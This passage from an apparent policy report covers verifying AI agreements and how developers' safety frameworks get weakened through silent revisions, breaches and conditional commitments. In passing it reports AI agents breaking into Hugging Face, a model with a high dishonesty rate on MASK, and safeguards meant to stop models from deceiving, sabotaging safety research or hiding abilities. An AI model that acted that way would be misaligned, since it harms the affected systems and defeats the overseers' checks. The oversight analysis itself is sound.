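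They also rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it can fail. A US indictment in 2026 accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and confirm the identity of the people showing them round. A state has far greater means to prepare a site for a visit than men accused of smuggling for profit.

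### Checking a sample of the declarations

A verifier cannot re-run everything that a data centre does, but it does not have to. If a fraction f of the declared workloads are false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the declarations are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false declaration, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. The total number of declarations hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work about equally well for 100,000 declarations and for 10 million. Rarer false declarations take more checks to find. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that it takes 3,200 checks to have a 96% chance of finding misreporting of 0.1%.

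The formula assumes that checking a false declaration always exposes it. If a check does so only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 checks to reach 95%. The operator must also commit to its declarations before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

If the verifier gives every declared job an equal chance of selection, its sample would almost certainly miss a banned training run listed among a million small jobs. The verifier should instead sample in proportion to computing time, so that a job using 1% of all chip-hours has a 1% chance of selection at each draw.

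Honest operators can also trigger alarms. A chip may fail during a job, or a re-run may give a slightly different answer. If each honest workload has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, 300 checks on an honest party will raise at least one alarm 26% of the time. With a new sample of 300 every month, an honest country could expect at least one false alarm in about three months of each year.

An alarm is therefore weak evidence by itself. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, with 1% of declarations false. After 300 checks and at least one alarm, that estimate should rise only to 29%. The rival is still more likely to be honest than not. Waiting for two alarms before treating the matter as serious cuts the risk of accusing an honest party from 26% to 4%, but also lowers the chance of catching a cheater from 96% to 84%. (The 96% is slightly higher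 than the 95% above because a false alarm can also draw attention to a cheater.)

An agreement can avoid some of this trade-off by specifying what happens after an alarm. The operator might have a week to explain it and hand over the relevant records. If that did not settle the matter, technical staff from both sides would re-run the workload at a facility they both trust, and visit the site if the results still did not match. Only unresolved cases would go to ministers. A second check removes random errors, but a fault caused by the workload itself would appear again. Without such a procedure, officials have to improvise under political pressure, and a broken chip may cause a diplomatic crisis.

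The procedure also needs a rule for a party that refuses to take part. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a breach, so the other side would not have to prove what the procedure would have revealed.

### Sites that are on nobody's list

Sampling cannot reveal an undeclared site, because the verifier draws its sample from the declarations. A country could pass all 300 checks honestly while training a banned model at an undeclared site.

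Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding unknown ones. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has not located most of them. The facilities it has identified hold only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

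Satellites can find large data centres. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried to hide it. They stress that the 10,000-chip detection limit rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

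A draft treaty by Scher and others would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer chips, so the sites that need monitoring will get smaller.

Following chips from the factory is easier than searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites. It works well for chips made after an agreement begins, but the parties still have to find those sold earlier. It also depends on production staying concentrated. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Bessent says China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to import as it builds its own supply, though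 he thinks it is probably many years behind. An agreement would have to count Chinese-made chips too, which inspectors could do only with access to Chinese factories.

### Restricting research is harder than restricting training

A limit on training would not stop progress if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same hardware, so some proposals would also ban certain research. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban, from whistleblowers and search warrants to automated reviews of code, but is uncertain how well countries could check it.

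The main difficulty is finding small clusters of chips, which can be enough to develop better algorithms. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s are more than most people own, but a cluster of that size is less than a thousandth the size of those that satellites can reliably find. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters this small.

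Violations of a research ban are also harder to define than violations of a limit on training compute, which sets a number of operations that a training run must not exceed. To enforce a research ban, inspectors would have to judge whether an idea is likely to advance frontier AI, which researchers themselves often cannot predict. The evidence of a violation may be a few lines of code or a conversation between colleagues.

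A ban on research that advances frontier AI is hard to verify, but two facts help. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to detect. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for auditors and interviewers to focus on. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

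Keeping new methods off large clusters might be more practical. Inspectors would review the code of every big training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still make discoveries, but it could not use them on any monitored cluster. This would slow a violator unless it also had a large hidden cluster.

If AI systems take over most of the research, the small number of human experts will no longer make a secret project easier to detect. Such a project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any staff who could talk to an inspector, so detection would depend even more on finding the hardware.

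### What the United States and China have given each other to check

The two governments have not yet agreed to any limit on chips, training or models. They have announced something much looser, and the methods described so far could check almost none of it.

| Announced | What others could confirm | What they could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue, with a session due by November 2026 | That officials met, and any text they published | Whether they were frank about their own models |
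| A channel for AI incidents | That someone answers at each end | That each side reports every incident it knows of |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Published doctrine | Who or what made the decision in a real operation |

The channel could be useful even without verification, because a quick call might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents was not deliberate. A message alone cannot do that, but logs from the company that ran the agents might help.

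The two governments can check each other's incident reports only if they agree on what must be reported, and neither side's text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA in October that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese website and damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

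With a clear rule, the country that suffers an intrusion could do some of the checking itself. If Chinese investigators traced an attack to an American model and Washington had sent no warning, they would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether Washington had hidden the incident or had never heard of it. Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need domestic rules that require companies to report serious incidents. Neither side could detect an incident that stayed inside the other's laboratories.

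The understanding on military decisions is harder still to verify. No written statement records it, and Bessent described it differently at two points in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow an autonomous system to make many smaller decisions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a much more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

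Even an agreed text would be difficult to check. Monitoring data centres would not help, because chip counts and power records cannot show whether an officer made a decision. Each government could publish its doctrine, and perhaps demonstrate its procedures to the other, but it would be very unlikely to hand over records of real operations. Human involvement could also easily become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions stay with humans. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still involved, so a state could comply fully with the agreement without making anyone safer.

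It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November, Bessent says that the United States has begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue". This describes setting up a forum and does not show that the session due in November had taken place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they had many other subjects to cover, and their meeting was not obviously the expert exchange they had promised. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November and did not say that it had happened.

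Officials may have met for the AI dialogue without publicity. In the trade talks, by contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times. A similar notice would be enough to confirm a meeting on AI.

More ambitious commitments may be a long way off. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on a specific test, each side could ask for evidence that the model on sale is the one that was tested, and the methods for checking declared workloads could then be applied.

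## How commitments change after they are made

Every verification method described so far compares conduct with a written commitment. But a developer can rewrite its safety framework, so an evaluator may find full compliance with a document that requires less than it did a year earlier. People often call any such weakening "drift", but the word covers four different things.

### Four things called drift

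In an *open revision*, the developer changes the text and identifies the change. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Its April 2026 version allows release once Meta has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) quotes Meta's change log, which records a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The evidence for an open revision is the two versions and the developer's account of the difference.

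A *silent revision* is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its account of the changes. In December 2023, OpenAI promised that when it released models, it would "continue to enable external research and government access." The April 2025 version of its framework leaves only a clause on third-party evaluation that OpenAI can apply at its discretion. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log covers this change. A reader can find a silent revision only by comparing the two versions and then checking the change log.

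In a *breach*, a company breaks a commitment without changing its text, so showing one requires comparing the wording in force on a given date with what the company did then. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

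In the fourth kind, the text and the company's conduct can stay the same while the world around them changes. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this *policy drift* in his work on American social policy. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would test models before release. Since then, models have become able to do serious damage while a company is still using them internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI finished external testing only after a period of broad internal use. A company can therefore keep its promise while the promise covers less of the risk. Identifying policy drift requires evidence about the technology, such as where incidents occur.

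Silent revisions and repeated breaches both cause implementation drift, because nobody openly decides to change what the parties agreed. In policy drift, the parties comply as much as before, but the agreement becomes less effective.

One commitment can go through several of these stages. After Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk, so the limit no longer applies to later models. Zhu found no published account of that revision.

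### Counting the changes that developers do not mention

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the frameworks from all twelve developers that have one, and what each published about its revisions. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu split the frameworks into individual commitments and looked for each one's counterpart in the next version. This produced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, including commitments that appeared only in the later version.

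A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was involved, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength was not.

For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or its group, but not what had happened to it. It was silent if the account did not point to it at all. Microsoft, for instance, partly announced a change to how often it reviews its framework. It used to promise a review every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting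 the update cadence", which does not reveal that reviews may become rarer.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not. Suppose a developer makes 20 material changes and announces 6 fully, 7 partly and 7 not at all. The strict rate is (7 + 7)/20, or 70%, and the lenient rate is 7/20, or 35%.

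Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The unannounced share was therefore 64% if it includes partly announced changes (the strict rate) and 30% if it does not (the lenient rate). The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them, so they have no rate.

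| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
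| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |

The rates depend on how finely a document is divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer explanations did not always identify more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and had the lowest rate of the eight. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to have higher rates, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

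Anthropic has also published *redlines*, copies of the document with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu treated these five revisions as fully disclosed and traced one of them to check. The redline marked all five material changes in that revision. Without the redline, two of those changes would have counted as silent on the strict measure.

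Developers sometimes replace a framework's file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. But Meta's replacement kept the version number 1.1 and removed the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered, so a model that only matched the most capable ones was no longer covered.

### Which way the changes go

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve revisions. In 230 of these changes (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. The 230 include changes that weakened a commitment in some ways and strengthened it in others, and leaving those out lowers the share to 70%.

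These figures exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That assumption is generous, since a new commitment may require very little. But developers have been adding commitments while weakening existing ones, so the 75% figure does not describe the frameworks as a whole.

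Weakenings were also harder to see than strengthenings. The lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the developer didn't mention it at all. On that measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be chance. The strict measure also counts changes that developers mentioned only in terms that hid their direction. On that measure, the figures were 70% and 52%, because developers were more likely to use such terms when the change was a weakening.

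Google DeepMind removed the example figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though its announcement described the company's definitions as "sharpened". The old text referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while the new one refers only to "historical rates". METR has since estimated a speed-up of about this kind at Anthropic. An evaluator who made a similar estimate at Google DeepMind could no longer compare it with a number in the threshold.

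Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found, in her work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, that specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing all its deviations together. The people who write a change log may likewise describe the themes they had in mind and miss individual commitments that changed under each theme. This would explain why change logs are patchy, but not why weakened commitments are less visible in them than strengthened ones. The theory of *decoupling*, in which organisations display formal rules that differ from what they do, fits that pattern better. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, because the writers may just be keener to describe what is new.

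### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, with help from a Claude model on the first pass. Zhu had also written the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. The checks also used Claude models, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

The models' codes agreed closely on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Two models that coded a sample of fifty changes scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum, even for tentative conclusions, is 0.667.

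Most of this disagreement was about whether changes were announced or partly announced, but some changes also moved between partly announced and silent. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to quote. The share of weakenings hardly changed, falling from 77% to 75%.

The gap between 70% and 52% is less certain than it looks, because the test that found it significant treats changes in the same revision as independent, which they are not. A more cautious approach is to compare whole revisions. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, a split that would occur by chance about 7% of the time if direction made no difference. Four of the eight also contained four or fewer strengthenings each.

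Zhu had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64% is high for documents of this kind. The study also covers only what companies wrote, and a company could loosen its published framework while its engineers became more careful.

### Why a list is better than a reason

The rules that California and the EU have adopted on revising frameworks ask for a justification or a general account of the changes. Zhu argues that developers should instead have to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A justification tells readers why a company revised its framework but may not help them find what it revised. Microsoft's change log, for example, gave regulatory obligations as the reason for changing its review schedule. An adequate entry would need only one more line:

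> Review of this framework: previously every six months, now at least every twelve. Weaker.

The list would matter most to auditors. An auditor who works from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline, and may certify that a company has kept its commitments after spending two years weakening them. Embedded evaluators who organise their work around a company's stated claims have the same problem if the company can change those claims between visits.

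A company would still decide which changes were material, so it could leave some off the list. A redline avoids this problem because software can produce it without judgement, but it does not distinguish important edits from trivial ones. The redline that Zhu traced had fifteen marked passages, six of them editorial, and no Anthropic text stated the direction of two of the five material changes. Developers would do best to publish both the list and a redline, so that readers could check that the list was complete.

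Firms would also have to keep old versions online. The change log for Anthropic's second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers four versions, but the first three were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu looked for them. Readers could see what Anthropic said it had changed but could not confirm it.

A list would not prevent a company from weakening its commitments. It would let other signatories, customers and governments notice in time to object.

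### Two revisions in detail, and a wider survey

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the old and new texts could be compared.

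xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, the company said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases with a statement that it may do so.

Google DeepMind changed similar words in September 2025. It had promised that it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through further testing and revised threat models, but in version 3.0 it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for an outsider to ask who approved a decision.

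Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria but did not conclude that either had become less safe. They note that a company may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, and that outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has adapted its commitments or weakened them unless it provides a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

Google DeepMind published a post about version 3.0, but Zhu found that the post clearly identified none of the 17 weakenings. The company's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Its account of that revision clearly identified eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

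The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had seven experts grade the conduct of nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They gave no company an overall grade above C+. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did.

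Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. The grades are best treated as informed opinion, but readers can check the claim about pause pledges against the frameworks. The index also records progress, crediting Google DeepMind with covering manipulation and misalignment and Meta with more detailed threat modelling. This fits Zhu's finding that frameworks have gained new commitments while their existing commitments have weakened.

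### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the claim is true, the release broke the law as well as a promise.

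OpenAI denied any breach. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed the result. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model.

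Critics disputed that the clause was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI breached an unchanged clause, as the critics' reading implies, or complied with a badly written one, as its own reading implies. OpenAI's defence has weaknesses even if one accepts its reading.

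OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company applied its cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. For autonomy, however, OpenAI treated a lack of positive evidence as enough reason to do without the safeguards. The same document describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks" and make coherent progress "across long horizons". Those phrases do not prove that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, but they make a precautionary approach harder to dismiss.

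The timing also counts against OpenAI, which wrote the clause and published the narrower reading together with the model that benefited from it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, for much the same reason. OpenAI could easily have amended the clause, since developers can revise their own frameworks. If it had done so a month earlier and listed the change, critics could have attacked the new rule but not accused OpenAI of breaking the old one.

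California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model. The question came up again after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in models it used internally on a large scale.

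A lack of published evidence can make a breach just as hard to establish. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for its Gemini model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said that it had run more. If it ran those before the release, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders had no results to check.

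### Telling learning from retreat

Developers wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience with them, so some of the rules were bound to be poor. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops. A company that could never revise its framework would have to follow rules it knew were wrong, and would probably promise less in the first place.

A strict rule can also distort the tests that trigger it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if crossing a threshold would burden a company so much that its staff hope not to find the capabilities they are testing for, a milder rule that they apply honestly may protect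 the public better.

The difficulty is that a company in retreat can give the same reasons. Some observable facts help to tell the two apart.

| | Points to learning | Points to retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company names a test result, incident or study that changed its mind | The company gives no reason, or only a general one |
| Replacement | A different safeguard serves the same aim | The safeguard disappears, or "will" becomes "may" |
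| Timing | No model is close to the old limit | A model has just reached or exceeded it |
| Direction | Some rules become stricter and others looser | Nearly all become looser |
| Account | The company lists what it loosened | The company describes only improvements |

xAI's removal of its MASK limit looks like retreat on nearly every count. The company gave no reason, put no other number in its place, and had already released a model that exceeded the limit. Microsoft's review schedule is a milder case. The company gave a reason, but twelve months is also the longest interval that the European code allows, so "aligning" with regulation meant dropping to the minimum.

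Other revisions are harder to classify. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment when a model had clearly improved or when six months of other improvements had built up. It defined clear improvement partly as a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Version 3.0 instead requires a risk report every three to six months. A regular schedule is easier for outsiders to check and may lead to more frequent assessments, but the old rule no longer triggers an assessment if a model's abilities jump just after a report. Meta's new rule for high-risk models could also be an improvement if Meta has good evidence that its safeguards make those models safe to release.

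None of these signs is conclusive. Suspicious timing can be innocent, because companies may learn most about a rule when a model comes close to it and they first have to work out what the rule requires. Changes that mostly loosen the rules can also be innocent if early drafters were generally too cautious. That explanation is weaker for a company that also removes its numerical thresholds, because removing them makes it harder to show that they were too strict.

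Companies could produce better evidence by applying the old and new versions of a framework side by side to the first two or three models after a revision. An outside evaluator would report what each version required and whether the company had done it. If every model satisfied both versions, the revision would have made no practical difference so far. If a model passed only under the new version, the company would have to explain why that model was safe to release, and readers could judge the explanation on a real case.

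## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A *conditional commitment* is a promise whose force depends on what other developers or states do. If it applies only while rivals behave in a certain way, a developer may be able to escape it without revising it. Conditions can weaken a promise, but they can also let a company promise more than it would risk promising alone.

### Four ways to write the same rule

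Suppose a developer wants a rule against releasing any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, unless strong safeguards are in place. A *unilateral promise* would apply whatever other companies did. A *promise conditional on others' restraint* would apply only once rivals held back too. With a *right to loosen*, the rule would apply from the start, but the developer could relax it if a rival reached the same capability without safeguards. A *joint promise with a common trigger* would commit every participating developer to hold back when a stated event occurs, such as one of their models passing a particular test.

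| Form | When the duty applies | If nobody knows what rivals are doing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | Always | It applies | The developer bears the whole cost |
| Conditional on others' restraint | Once rivals hold back | It does not apply | One holdout can stop it from ever applying |
| Right to loosen | Until a rival lacks safeguards | It applies | One careless rival can release everyone |
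| Joint promise | After the agreed event | It applies once someone establishes the event | Rivals have to negotiate it, which may be illegal |

### Four developers, one of which never signs

Call the developers A, B, C and D. D never signs anything and releases a dangerous model without safeguards.

Suppose firms A, B and C compete with firm D, which refuses to hold back. If A, B and C have made unilateral promises, they keep their safeguards and may lose customers to D. If each has promised to hold back only when all its rivals do, none of the promises takes effect.

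When firms may loosen their safeguards because rivals lack them, one firm's loosening can allow the next to loosen too. Suppose firm A may loosen when one rival lacks safeguards, firm B when two do, and firm C when three do. A fourth firm without safeguards would allow A to loosen, and if A then counts as lacking safeguards, B could follow, and then C.

1. D releases its model, which allows A to drop its safeguards.
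2. A and D now both lack safeguards, so B may drop its own.
3. With three rivals unprotected, C may do the same.

A, B and C have complied with their commitments throughout, yet no safeguards remain. C would never have loosened because of D alone.

Judging each step by the risk it adds has a similar effect. Suppose D's model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and each developer that loosens adds one percentage point. A considers the rise from 10% to 11% small, and B and C then think the same of the rises to 12% and 13%. Each step increases the risk by a tenth or less, but together they increase it by three tenths.

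A *minimum-participation rule* brings an agreement into force only when enough parties have joined, and ends it if too many leave. Suppose each developer that holds back loses 10 but gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 4. If developers A, B and C all hold back, each gets 3 × 4 − 10, or 2. Without the rule, A does better by leaving, because it still gets 8 from the restraint of B and C and loses nothing. The same is true for B and C. With a minimum of three, A's departure would end the agreement and leave A with 0 instead of 2, so A stays.

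D gets 12 without holding back, so it has no reason to sign, but it cannot block the agreement by staying out, as it could if the minimum were four. The rule also works only if restraint by three developers is worthwhile for those three. If competition from D raised the cost of holding back to 13, A, B and C would each lose by doing so.

Requiring firms to justify loosening their commitments can stop the chain at its first step. A would have to publish evidence that D's model is dangerous and unprotected, and show that its own loosening would not noticeably raise the overall risk. If A succeeded, the requirement would only delay B and C, unless they also had to count the risk that others had already added. With that added requirement, C would have to defend a rise in risk from 10% to 13%.

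### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

The main text of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a unilateral promise. It applied when a model needed a higher security standard, called ASL-3, that Anthropic had not yet met. If another model in training proved at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

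In a footnote added to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic.

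| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
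| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case that most resembles a race, and the appendix creates no duty to delay in that case. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. If so, Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic would also struggle to find strong evidence that OpenAI had contained catastrophic risk. Probably neither duty to delay would have applied in autumn 2026, even to a model that met Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" (roughly, able to double the pace of AI progress).

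Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other situations. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. This wording expresses an intention, and outsiders could not show that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing. Some duties still apply whatever rivals do, including publishing regular risk reports.

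### The case for dropping the unilateral pause

Anthropic's reasoning, from the new policy and from the announcement by Anthropic (2026), has five premises:

1. The risk to society depends on all frontier developers, not on one.
2. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.
3. A unilateral pause could therefore leave the world less safe.
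4. No company can provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible", and likely to need help from national security agencies.
5. Governments have acted slowly, and tests of dangerous capabilities have been too ambiguous to support a strong case for joint action.

Anthropic concludes that it should promise what it can achieve alone and recommend the rest for everyone.

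The argument depends most on the second premise, which is also the least certain. A pause by a leading developer might prompt a government to act or a rival to follow. The premise also assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than its competitors. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them pauses. The fourth premise does not support the conclusion without the second, because the old policy required a company that could not secure its model to stop.

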